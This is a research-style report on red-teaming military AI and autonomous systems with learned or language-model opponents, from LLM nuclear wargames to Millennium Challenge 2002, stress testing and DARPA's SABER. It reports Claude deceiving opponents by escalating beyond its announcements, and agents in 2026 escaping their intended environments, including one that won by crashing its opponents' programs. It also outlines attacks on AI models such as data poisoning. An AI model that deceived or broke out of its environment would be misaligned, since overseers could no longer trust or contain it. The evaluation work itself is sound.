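The game's design also encouraged escalation. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, never a milder one, and this happened at least once in 86% of games. Some of the briefings were provocative, and Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing the role it was given.

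Even so, the models showed a kind of deception that equilibrium solvers lack. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them 70% of the time at middle levels. Its opponents did not adapt, although the record of past turns showed the pattern. A human commander might similarly build trust over small matters and then exploit it. It is less certain that Claude planned this from the start, since a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

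The 95% figure is weak evidence of how human leaders would behave, because no people played Payne's game. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategy only after researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Two explanations for the escalation have different consequences for anyone designing a red force. One, proposed by Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, is the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use. Training on this literature gives a model many more arguments for escalating than for stopping.

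League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, suggest that the objectives matter more. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used.

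League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If three runs all avoid nuclear use, for example, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). Unlike Payne's games, theirs also had no set goals and no menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference kept the first two versions calm.

Payne's results suggest that objectives can't be the whole explanation. In the same scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at nuclear signalling for 40. Each result comes from a single game, but the gap is very large. Researchers could separate the causes by running every combination of model, objective and move format a few hundred times, which would be cheap because no people have to attend.

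### An AI Russia against NATO officers

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In it, 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT that Wolfe calls 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

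The institute's instructions gave weights to different parts of the Russian state, with the most weight on Putin's regime, and included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In each of five turns, the model had to use these to produce one national decision. A human gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. The NATO players had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response by majority.

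When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The response split the NATO players. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. Participants and outside experts on Russia found this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action realistic.

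Participants also found the AI too calm. It never made a direct nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or took a disproportionate step. The Russia it played had no supply problems, corruption or confused orders. Some thought it increased the pressure step by step regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers.

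Experts criticised this model for being too measured, whereas Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game. The models and crises differed, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast. The institute penalised escalation, while some of Payne's briefings urged leaders to seize the moment.

The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for such zones. A real government might invent a legal claim on purpose, but players can't treat a false claim as a bluff if they suspect the software made an error.

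Wolfe suggests giving the AI a detailed profile of the leader, including what humiliates him and when he takes risks. This might make the AI act more like a Russian leader, but profiles don't always work. In 2024, models told to play pacifists and sociopaths failed to do so convincingly. Even if the profile works, the players will be facing the designers' theory of Putin, and the game can't test whether that theory is right.

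Wolfe also says that the AI did well at forcing the sort of difficult choices a human red team would. The exercise can't establish this because it had no human red team. The attachés and four Russia experts judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible, which is a weaker test because a move can be plausible without being one that Russians, or people playing Russians, would choose.

### Cheap opponents and human ones

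Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who fight wars. They call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people hold grudges and forget things, and that a model that does neither will miss some of what happens in a real crisis.

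The case for AI opponents is mainly practical. Garinet and Murphy say in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (2026) that a good human red team needs experienced people, long preparation and constant attention from instructors. They argue that AI could give officers in training more varied opponents that adapt to them. League and Dawson point out that human players are also an imperfect sample, and that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours.

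The claim of variety needs some qualification. League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times measures its habits precisely but doesn't remove them. Changing the characters' personalities made no difference in 2024, and the Arctic opponent seemed predictable after only five turns. But Payne's three models played very differently from one another, so using several models probably adds more variety than running one repeatedly.

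Panda and Reddie's objection is right when the goal is to predict what human leaders would do. It is weaker for training, because an officer can learn from an unrealistic enemy as long as the lesson also applies to real ones. It is also weaker if future governments let AI systems shape their decisions, as League and Dawson expect, since the models' tendencies would then be part of an adversary's behavior.

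### What a fair comparison would require

To find out whether a model plays red as people do, researchers would need human and AI red teams to play the same scenario against similar blue teams. Both kinds of red team should have the same information, objectives, permitted moves and time. Blue should not know which kind it faces. Replies that arrive within seconds would reveal the AI, so the organisers would have to delay them. Someone should also rewrite every move in a standard format before blue and the judges see it, because the writing style might reveal whether a person or a model wrote it.

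The human red players should know the adversary well, and there should be many teams. Even with unlimited AI games, a comparison with 48 human teams would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in how often red takes a given action. The researchers should also measure how much the human teams differ from one another. If two teams of Russia experts disagree as much with each other as with the AI, the AI's choices are within the human range for that game.

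The designers should settle the AI's instructions before the comparison, or adjust them on one set of scenarios and test them on another. Otherwise they could keep rewriting the instructions until the AI matched the people by chance. Even a perfect match would show only that the AI plays Russia as Western experts do. Records of real crises could provide a further check, though there are few of them and the famous ones are probably in the model's training data.

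### What matters for testing an autonomous system

Most of these findings concern people making decisions in a crisis. A drone defence doesn't choose between concession and nuclear war, so the escalation rates are irrelevant to testing it. The split among the NATO players and the absence of Putin's personality are also irrelevant, unless the test also covers the commanders who decide when to use the system. But if the system under test is a language model that advises commanders, the games run by Rivera and Payne are direct tests of similar systems, and a tendency to escalate is a fault in the system itself.

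The effect of instructions matters for any test with a language-model red force. Changing one objective apparently turned League and Dawson's games from peaceful to nuclear. A red commander told to destroy a radar may attack very differently from one told to preserve its drones. Testers should publish the exact instructions with the results and repeat the test with several objectives, with and without deadlines.

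Factual errors matter too, but a good combat simulator can catch many of them. If a language-model opponent orders drones to fly further than their batteries allow, the simulated drones will run out of power, whereas a language model acting as adjudicator might let them arrive.

The greater problem is that the model may attack badly, in which case a win for blue proves little. Testers could instead use the model to generate plans and a search algorithm to work out the details. The model might produce ten ways to attack a base, such as sending decoys first or waiting for the defenders to reload, and an evolutionary algorithm could then adjust the routes and timing of each. A language model could also give a military league more varied starting strategies than a single scripted expert can.

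## Can an optimiser imitate an enemy who changes the rules?

Search algorithms and trained agents can attack only within a simulation, while a human enemy can do something its builders left out. The most famous example in American wargaming is Millennium Challenge 2002, in which a retired Marine general sank much of a simulated US fleet within minutes. People still disagree about whether he found a weakness in the fleet or in the simulation.

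### The sinking of a simulated fleet

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. To assess new ideas about fast, information-led warfare, the command linked 42 computer models to live troops on training grounds and set the war in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The enemy, red, was a rogue commander in a country that most people took to be Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired lieutenant general, played him with a team of 90 against a blue team of 350.

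Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, draws on interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue sent red an eight-point ultimatum ending in a demand for surrender. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, so Van Riper decided to strike first. When the fleet came within range, he fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives attacked. Together they overwhelmed Aegis, the fleet's system for tracking and intercepting missiles. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. OODA Loop, a website that drew on a report in Inside the Pentagon, describes a fleet of 16.

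Van Riper had prepared the attack so that blue would hear little and ignore what it saw. Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights to clear aircraft for take-off. The day before the ultimatum expired, red rehearsed the strike over land with about two thirds of the planned number of aircraft, and blue did not react. According to leaks described in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), red's boats had also sailed the same patterns repeatedly until they looked normal. The signal to attack was a code word in the call to prayer on the radio.

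The exercise could not end there, because live troops were waiting to practise a landing and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had the ships refloated. Blue learned from the first attack and fought off later ones, but the controllers also restricted red more and more. They forbade it to shoot at transport aircraft or use chemical weapons, and told it to leave its air defences in the open. Van Riper stepped down as red's commander after six days.

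His report says that Blue then could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the enemy commander in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day until special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August. The Pentagon took eleven years to release a censored version of the report, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

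Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But the command's final report, as Zenko quotes it, says that red's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Myers (2002), an analyst for the command, wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that most participants judged the exercise a success. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say that teachers use it as an example of how not to run a wargame; Anderson was on the red team. The exercise may have been a useful test of how a headquarters shares information, which was one of its purposes, but after the first week it was not a test against a free enemy.

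### Had he beaten the fleet or the simulator?

In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing, Kernan blamed the losses largely on two problems that testers would now call simulator artifacts. The first was that the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to match them. The fleet therefore appeared just off red's shore instead of over the horizon, and Van Riper attacked at about that time. The second was that the staff had switched off the ships' simulated self-defence weapons because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

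Van Riper's report contains a partial answer. According to the report, the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, because they had worked back from the minimum number of ships blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience had judged the damage to be far worse. Reviewers then discovered that some of blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the linked models. When the officer recounted without any hits by air-launched missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser Antietam.

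But the recount corrected only one fault. It did not move the fleet back over the horizon. Ships that could detect the boats and missiles from further away might have stopped many more of them.

Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post, adds that exercise rules often let red guess where a fleet must be, whereas a real enemy would have to find it. It also repeats one analyst's claim that the small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. In the comments, the blogger mentions reports that the couriers' messages arrived as fast as radio, but says he can't tell whether this is true. If so, the attack was much too easy to coordinate. The U.S. Naval Institute's article points out that hitting all the major ships at once would have been difficult, and that ships that weren't hit immediately might have defended themselves. A rerun with slow couriers,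 working defences and the fleet at its normal distance would have settled much of this argument.

Some artifacts helped blue. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than it could have owned in 2007. Red could not start a major attack at night and could launch ballistic missiles only at certain hours because the simulation was tied to real warning systems.

Faults in the missile models cannot explain why the attack surprised blue's staff. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment's design, said at the briefing that he had watched both sides and had seen the attack coming, while blue's staff "had absolutely no idea". Blue had noted in its intelligence summary that red's aircraft seemed to be training to hit a valuable ship with several weapons at once, but the staff did not act on this. So the exercise gives fairly good evidence that blue's planning methods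 could miss an attack, even though it is poor evidence that the attack would have sunk 19 ships.

When Van Riper complained about the restrictions, Kernan told him he was "playing out of character" and that the real enemy would never have behaved this way. A red force anchored to the command's idea of the enemy would probably not have launched the attack that blue's commander later described as a great lesson.

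### What a search cannot reach

The couriers show an advantage that a human red force has over any optimiser, which is that people can argue with the umpire. The controllers used a computer model to work out how blue's strikes affected red's communications. They believed that once the strikes had destroyed certain parts of the network, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. Van Riper reports that they changed their minds only after detailed briefings on how red really passed its orders. A learned opponent could only have chosen among the forms of communication that the software offered.

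This limit has a simple formal statement. Let A be the set of actions the simulator gives red, and Π(A) the set of all policies that use only those actions. If u(π, β) is the damage that red policy π does to blue policy β under the simulator's physics and scoring, the worst result a perfect search can find is

W_A(β) = max over π in Π(A) of u(π, β)

Now suppose someone adds an action, which gives a larger set A′. Then

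W_A′(β) ≥ W_A(β)

because red can still do everything it could do before. Nothing in the inequality limits the size of the increase. More computing brings a search closer to W_A, but says nothing about W_A′.

The earlier example of the base shows how much one action can matter. Blue could guard the north or the south, and its best defence was to guard the south two times in three, for an average loss of 2 points. Suppose blue can also search civilian trucks near the base, but doing so leaves the north and south unguarded. As long as red can attack only from the north or south, searching trucks is pointless, and a blue force trained in that game would learn never to do it. Then someone adds an action that lets red launch drones from a truck parked beside the base, doing 12 points of damage unless blue is searching.

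| | Red attacks north | Red attacks south | Red launches from trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue guards north | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Blue guards south | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Blue searches trucks | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The old defence now loses 12 points every time red uses the trucks. In the new game, blue's best plan is to search trucks two-thirds of the time, guard the south the rest of the time and never guard the north, which holds its average loss to 4 points. The old defence's exploitability has therefore risen from zero to 12 − 4 = 8. Running the original search for longer would not have revealed this weakness, because the defence was perfect in the game being searched.

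Ukraine carried out a real attack of this kind in June 2025. Its security service hid more than 100 small drones in wooden cabins on trucks, sent the trucks deep into Russia and launched the drones by remote control near air bases. They hit bombers as far away as Siberia, thousands of kilometres from the front. A simulation that let small drones take off only from Ukrainian territory would have shown no risk to those bases from small drones, because none could fly that far.

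### Combinations, inventions, aims and victims

Whether the truck attack counts as a new action depends on the model. Trucks, small drones and remote control already existed. If a simulator lets any vehicle carry and launch any drone, the attack is only a new combination of moves, and search is good at finding those, as the evolved decoy boats of Ranjeet and colleagues showed. Van Riper's strike was also largely a combination. The models included missiles, aircraft and boats, and a strong search might well have learned to make them arrive together.

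Designers can therefore gain a lot by giving red small, general actions such as "load", "drive", "wait" and "launch" instead of complete tactics such as "air raid". But red then has many more possible sequences of actions to search. If it chooses at random among ten actions at each step, it will complete a particular 12-step attack about once in a trillion attempts. General actions also give red more ways to exploit faults in the simulator.

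Other innovations need physics that the model lacks. In 2024, Russian forces began using large numbers of small attack drones that trail an optical fibre back to the operator, and Ukrainian forces soon did the same. Radio jamming does not affect these drones. In a simulator where every drone has a radio link and a jammer cuts it with some probability, red can fly its drones lower, spread them out or attack the jammer first, but no combination of these moves gives a drone a fibre link. Someone has to add the fibre to the simulator, along with its weight, limited length and risk of snagging. Blue might also have learned to rely on jamming because it worked in training.

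The score can hide new aims in the same way. If red earns points only for damage to the base, it will never send cheap drones every night to exhaust the crews or use up expensive interceptors, unless that leads to more damage before the simulation ends. An enemy who wants television pictures of a burning fuel tank may accept an attack that has almost no military effect. Developers can train red with several scores, but only for aims they have already thought of.

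In Millennium Challenge, red also attacked targets that the simulation did not include. The simulation represented much of red's infrastructure but none of blue's or neutral countries', so people had to assess attacks on those targets by hand. Van Riper used terrorist groups to attack governments that let blue use their bases and airspace. In his report, he lists 13 successful attacks outside blue's area of operations and nine inside it, and says that most had no measurable effect on blue because the controllers never worked out the consequences. The controllers also refused his request to shoot down an airliner carrying blue's reinforcements, because the computer running the deployment schedule had too little free memory to change it.

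A human commander could keep attacking such targets because he believed the attacks would matter in a real war. An optimiser in the same simulation would soon have learned that the attacks were worthless there and stopped making them. If a learned opponent never uses a certain kind of attack, the reason may therefore be only that the simulation gave that attack no effect.

### Adding surprises by hand

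*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes military work under SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on agents that can cope with novelty. In its example, a simulated air strike, an AI-controlled fighter must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays the same, but when the range increases, the agent doesn't detect the change and keeps sending aircraft that get shot down.

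The team sorts possible changes into eight levels and gives examples of each for this mission.

| Level | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town lies near the target |
| Agents | The missiles fly further |
| Actions | A launcher can move, or is a decoy |
| Relations | One of the fighter's sensors stops sending data |
| Interactions | A sensor sends false data |
| Rules | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
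| Goals | A launcher stops guarding the store and hunts the fighter |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

The software runs a series of battles and introduces a change after a certain number of them. The agent scores 1 for completing the mission, 0.5 for aborting it and 0 for failing. Testers also record whether it noticed the change and identified it correctly. These measures are more informative than a win rate alone because an agent that recognises an unfamiliar threat and turns back has done something useful.

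Changes can also vary in size. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing the new missile range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km (standard deviation 2 km) for an easy test, 55 km (2.5 km) for a medium one and 60 km (3 km) for a hard one. The distributions overlap slightly, so the missile in an easy test would outrange the one in a medium test about 6% of the time. The team began with fixed values and planned to add random variation later.

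These tests measure how blue handles a surprise written by people, not whether red could have generated it. They are still valuable, because nobody can list every future weapon, and a blue system that detects when its assumptions have failed may survive one that no tester foresaw. The examples must also stay secret from blue's developers, who could otherwise train it on all eight.

### Searching over the rules

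Testers can automate part of this work by turning the simulator's assumptions into switches. One switch might control whether drones can take off from civilian vehicles, and another whether jamming affects them. An outer search changes the switches, and an inner search trains red under each set of rules. Gamebreaker looked for rule changes that would unbalance a game. The same idea would work here, with each rule change scored by the damage to the system under test.

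With 30 such switches, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, so testers could try them all in 465 training runs. Trying every combination would take more than a billion. Testers would get a list of the assumptions that blue's safety depends on most, and intelligence officers could then ask which of them an enemy might be able to break. In the base example, the switch for trucks would rank near the top.

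This extends the limit but does not remove it, because the search can flip only the switches that someone has thought to install, and the most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody realised they were making. An officer could use the eight levels as a checklist to look for others, asking, for instance, which objects in the simulation are only scenery and what would happen if the enemy used them.

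Language models can help with that question because they needn't choose from a fixed list of actions, as in free-text wargames such as Snow Globe. A tester could describe a base and its defences and ask for 50 ways to attack it that the simulation does not allow. Engineers would still have to add each promising idea to the simulator, with its cost, its chance of discovery and its physical limits, before an optimiser could work out how to use it well.

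A model will often suggest ideas that people have already written down. These can still help, since testers forget things and the next enemy may reuse tactics from an old war. Van Riper fired missiles from commercial ships in a 2002 war game, and launching drones from civilian trucks is a small variation on that tactic. But such suggestions are weak evidence that a model can invent new tactics.

Wartime innovations could provide a better test. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before June 2025, describe a Russian air base as it was then and ask for a ranked list of possible attacks. They would record where the truck attack ranked and how many of the proposals above it were unworkable. Ideally, they would compare the model with officers who don't know about the operation, though there are probably few of them by now. The test would also need to cover many innovations,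 including failed ones, because a model that proposes hundreds of attacks will include some famous ones by luck. The judges would have to decide in advance how closely a proposal must match the real attack, so that "use sabotage" doesn't count as predicting drones hidden in the roofs of trucks.

In 2026, AI agents under test also acted outside the environments their developers had intended for them. These incidents show that an agent with access to general-purpose software can have many more actions available than its designers intended, and can find some of the extra ones by itself. The five-in-a-row player that won by crashing its opponents' programs did something similar. The incidents don't show that an agent can think of an action its environment doesn't already permit, or that it understands what a human enemy would want. The same agent could not hire a truck in a combat simulator that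 lets red choose only headings, speeds and launch times.

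## What can testers conclude from a learned opponent's results?

If red beats the system under test and testers can replay the win, there is at least one way to defeat that system in the simulation. The checks for simulator artifacts help testers judge whether the attack would also work outside the simulator. If red never wins, testers can't tell from that result alone whether the system has no weakness that red could exploit or red failed to find one.

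A trained red force therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If *u* is its average score against blue and *v* is the value of the game, then

exploitability ≥ u − v

This bound can be useless. In the earlier example of the base, a blue force that always guards the south has an exploitability of 1, and the value of the game, *v*, is 2 points. If a poorly trained red attacks north and south equally often, it does an average of 1.5 points of damage, and the bound is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Exploitability is never negative, so the testers have learned nothing about blue from the bound. In a realistic simulation nobody knows *v*, so testers can only report the damage that red did.

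### Budget and access

A win rate therefore means little unless testers know how much effort went into achieving it. The table shows invented results for one air defence system against two red forces. One red force can only play against the system, while the other also has a full copy of its software.

| Practice battles | Red's win rate, play only | Red's win rate, full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 4% |
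| 10,000 | 1% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 61% |

A supplier could truthfully report that red wins 0% of battles, and a critic that it wins 61%. An enemy who has only watched a few engagements is probably closest to the top of the middle column. One who has captured the system intact and can run its software at home is closer to the bottom right.

In the middle column, red's win rate is rising at its fastest rate when training stops, so 25% is clearly not the worst case. In the last column it is levelling off, which is mild evidence that this training method has found most of what it can, though another method might find more.

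### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose that red loses all 300 runs of a test. If blue's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After about 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

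The runs have to be independent. If the testers ran each of 30 starting positions ten times, and the starting position almost always decides the result, they have about 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The 1% figure also applies only to that red force in those scenarios. The retrained KataGo won 400 straight games against the original cyclic attacker, which puts an upper bound of 0.75% on the attacker's win rate, but after more training that attacker won 47% of games.

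Testing against more red forces helps, but it slightly complicates the statistics. If 20 red forces each lose all 300 of their runs, testers can be 95% confident that blue's failure rate is below 2% against every one of them. The bound for a single red force would be 1%, but each extra comparison adds another chance to be wrong.

### How much does a rare tactic matter?

Now suppose that red finds a tactic that defeats blue in 30% of runs, such as hiding drones behind a civilian airliner. The 30% is not an estimate of how often blue will fail in war, because the enemy may seldom use the tactic. If *w* is the share of attacks that use each tactic and *f* is blue's failure rate against it, the overall rate is

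P(failure) = Σ_k w_k · f_k

If intelligence officers expect the airliner tactic in 2% of attacks, and blue fails at most 1% of the time against everything else, its overall failure rate is at most 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%.

The 2% is the least reliable number in this calculation, because an enemy who learns that the tactic works will use it more. If he uses it in half of his attacks, the limit rises to 15.5%. It may be more useful to calculate how often the enemy could use the tactic before the system no longer met the army's requirement. If the army requires a failure rate of no more than 5%, the system meets that requirement as long as the enemy uses the tactic in fewer than about 14% of attacks. A commander can judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact figure. The calculation also assumes that the enemy would carry out the tactic as well as the trained red force did.

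### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing builds likelihood into the search itself. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when their aircraft might collide. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. If p(x | s) is the probability of manoeuvre *x* in situation *s*, the search earned the following rewards:

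- log p(x | s) at each step before the end of the run
- a fixed bonus if the run ended in a failure
- −d if it ended without one, where *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences score higher. For example, a collision that needs three manoeuvres with a probability of 1% each has a one-in-a-million chance, and its logarithms add up to −13.8. One that needs five manoeuvres with a probability of 10% each has a one-in-100,000 chance and scores −11.5, so the search ranks it higher. If the bonus is large enough, the search looks first for any failure and then for a more likely one. The distance *d* guides it towards near misses until it finds a failure.

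The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers couldn't see its internal state. Their search instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so testers can replay any failure by reusing its seeds.

Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. It found more when it ran for longer, whereas ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, they are uncertain whether a failure was impossible or the search missed it.

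The 18% measures how many encounters someone could steer into a near collision, not how often near collisions normally happen. In ordinary simulations of almost 6 million encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had a near collision in about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of that share.

Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one, ACAS X told three aircraft to climb at the same rate, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs and each had received conflicting messages. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Other failures depended on pilots suddenly flying towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues say such failures are even rarer than their model predicted, because pilots receive early traffic warnings that the simulator left out.

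A second version of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace, from 2,700 starting situations, and kept the ten best flight paths from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths and TCAS alone in 39. The 28 paths came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the path counts understate the difference. A test authority could use the same method to check whether a software update has given a weapon new weaknesses.

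Adaptive stress testing is harder to apply to an enemy. Lee and colleagues had a model of civilian flying based on a large body of radar data, but a model of enemy behaviour would have all the problems of an anchor policy. The method is probably better suited to the non-adversarial parts of a battle, such as weather, sensor noise and civilian traffic.

### Opponents that the developers have never met

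The failed Go defences showed that a system trained against the test's own red force can pass by memorising that force's behaviour. Testers therefore need held-out opponents, which the developers have never seen or trained against.

A lower score against held-out opponents doesn't prove memorisation, because those opponents may be stronger. Testers can check this by comparing the training and held-out opponents against a reference defender that has trained against neither group. The table gives invented win rates.

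| | Opponents from blue's training | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | 95% | 70% |
| Reference defender | 60% | 58% |

The reference defender does about equally well against both groups, so the groups are probably about equally hard. Most of the system's 25-point drop then comes from familiarity with its training opponents. If the reference defender had fallen from 60% to 35%, stronger opponents could explain the system's whole drop.

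The number of opponents matters as well as the number of battles. If testers train ten red forces separately and none can beat blue, as many as 26% of the red forces that the training method produces might still be able to. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 separately trained red forces, none of which can beat blue, and training that many could be very expensive. It also makes sense to include opponents from other sources, such as evolutionary search or human players, since opponents trained in the same way may share the same gaps.

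Held-out opponents become less reliable as a test when they are reused to choose between versions of a system. Suppose developers submit 20 equally good versions, and each version's score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best score will overstate the system's performance by about 5.6 points on average, even if the developers never see the opponents. The final test should therefore use opponents that were not used to choose the version.

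### US guidance and SABER

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing already has a similar rule for data. It tells testers to withhold from the developers an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data. The set should include both familiar and unfamiliar cases and grow over time. The Department of Defense could extend this rule to opponents fairly easily, but the manual is mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning.

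The manual requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoning its training data, deceiving it with misleading inputs and extracting information from it. Its instructions for validating simulations focus on how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment, and don't separately require testers to validate the simulated enemy. A tester could therefore follow these instructions carefully and still use a simulated enemy that never adapts.

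The Pentagon has also issued guidebooks for developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being developed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, presents the second as guidance for systems that must act independently in contested environments.

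The most relevant American programme is DARPA's SABER, which aims to build an exemplary AI red team for the armed forces. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), says that most earlier research gave attackers unrestricted access to a model and perfect control of its inputs. Such experiments show the most an attack might achieve, and its effect in the field could be much smaller.

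SABER plans two exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make drones fail their missions. The red team can combine physical tricks, attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will compare four levels of access, from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to hidden-box (apparently none), and the red team's computing resources will count as part of its effectiveness.

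Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, gives the formula for that effectiveness in slides for bidders:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C), with P = N / B

B is blue's performance without an attack and N its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. (For drones, the slides list N as the mission failure rate, which would lower red's score when its attacks succeed. The intended figure is presumably the success rate under attack.)

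The formula rightly counts effort, but a single number can hide what changed. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 km/h to 6, so P = 0.6, and T and C are both 0.5. With equal weights, R is 1.88. If the red team then halves its time and cost, R rises by 45%, to 2.73. That exceeds SABER's goal of a 40% improvement by the fourth experiment, even though the attack slows the vehicle no further. Testers should publish P, T and C separately.

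SABER's red team consists mainly of people with specialised tools, so it isn't yet a learned opponent. Bastian's long-term aim is a software agent that recommends attacks based on a description of the system. DARPA awarded contracts in February 2026, including one for $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to BidPulsar, a contract-tracking site. No results from the exercises appear to be public, and many may stay secret, since participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

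It is also unclear whether results against a learned opponent have ever decided a purchase. Shephard reports that the tests of AI-controlled F-16s should inform other programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed ones. That is a much weaker link between testing and buying than a contract that depends on beating a learned opponent. DARPA's published accounts of ACE, Gamebreaker and SCEPTER describe no purchase decided this way, though such a decision could well be secret.

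### A minimum report

A test authority could require anyone who presents results from a learned opponent to report the following. Testers will already have most of this information and would mainly need to add the held-out opponents and the reference defender.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the system under test, and whether it could learn during the test | Version 4.2, frozen |
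| How red trained, what earned it reward and which actions it had | Reinforcement learning from a scripted start, reward for damage only, 12 actions |
| Red's access to the system | Unlimited practice against it, no access to its software |
| Red's win rate at several training budgets | 1% after 10,000 battles, 6% after 100,000, 25% after a million and still rising |
| The number of runs, starting positions and separately trained red forces, including those that failed | 20 red forces with 300 runs each, all from different starting positions; 17 never won |
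| Blue's results against familiar and held-out opponents, with a reference defender | Blue 95% and 70%, reference defender 60% and 58% |
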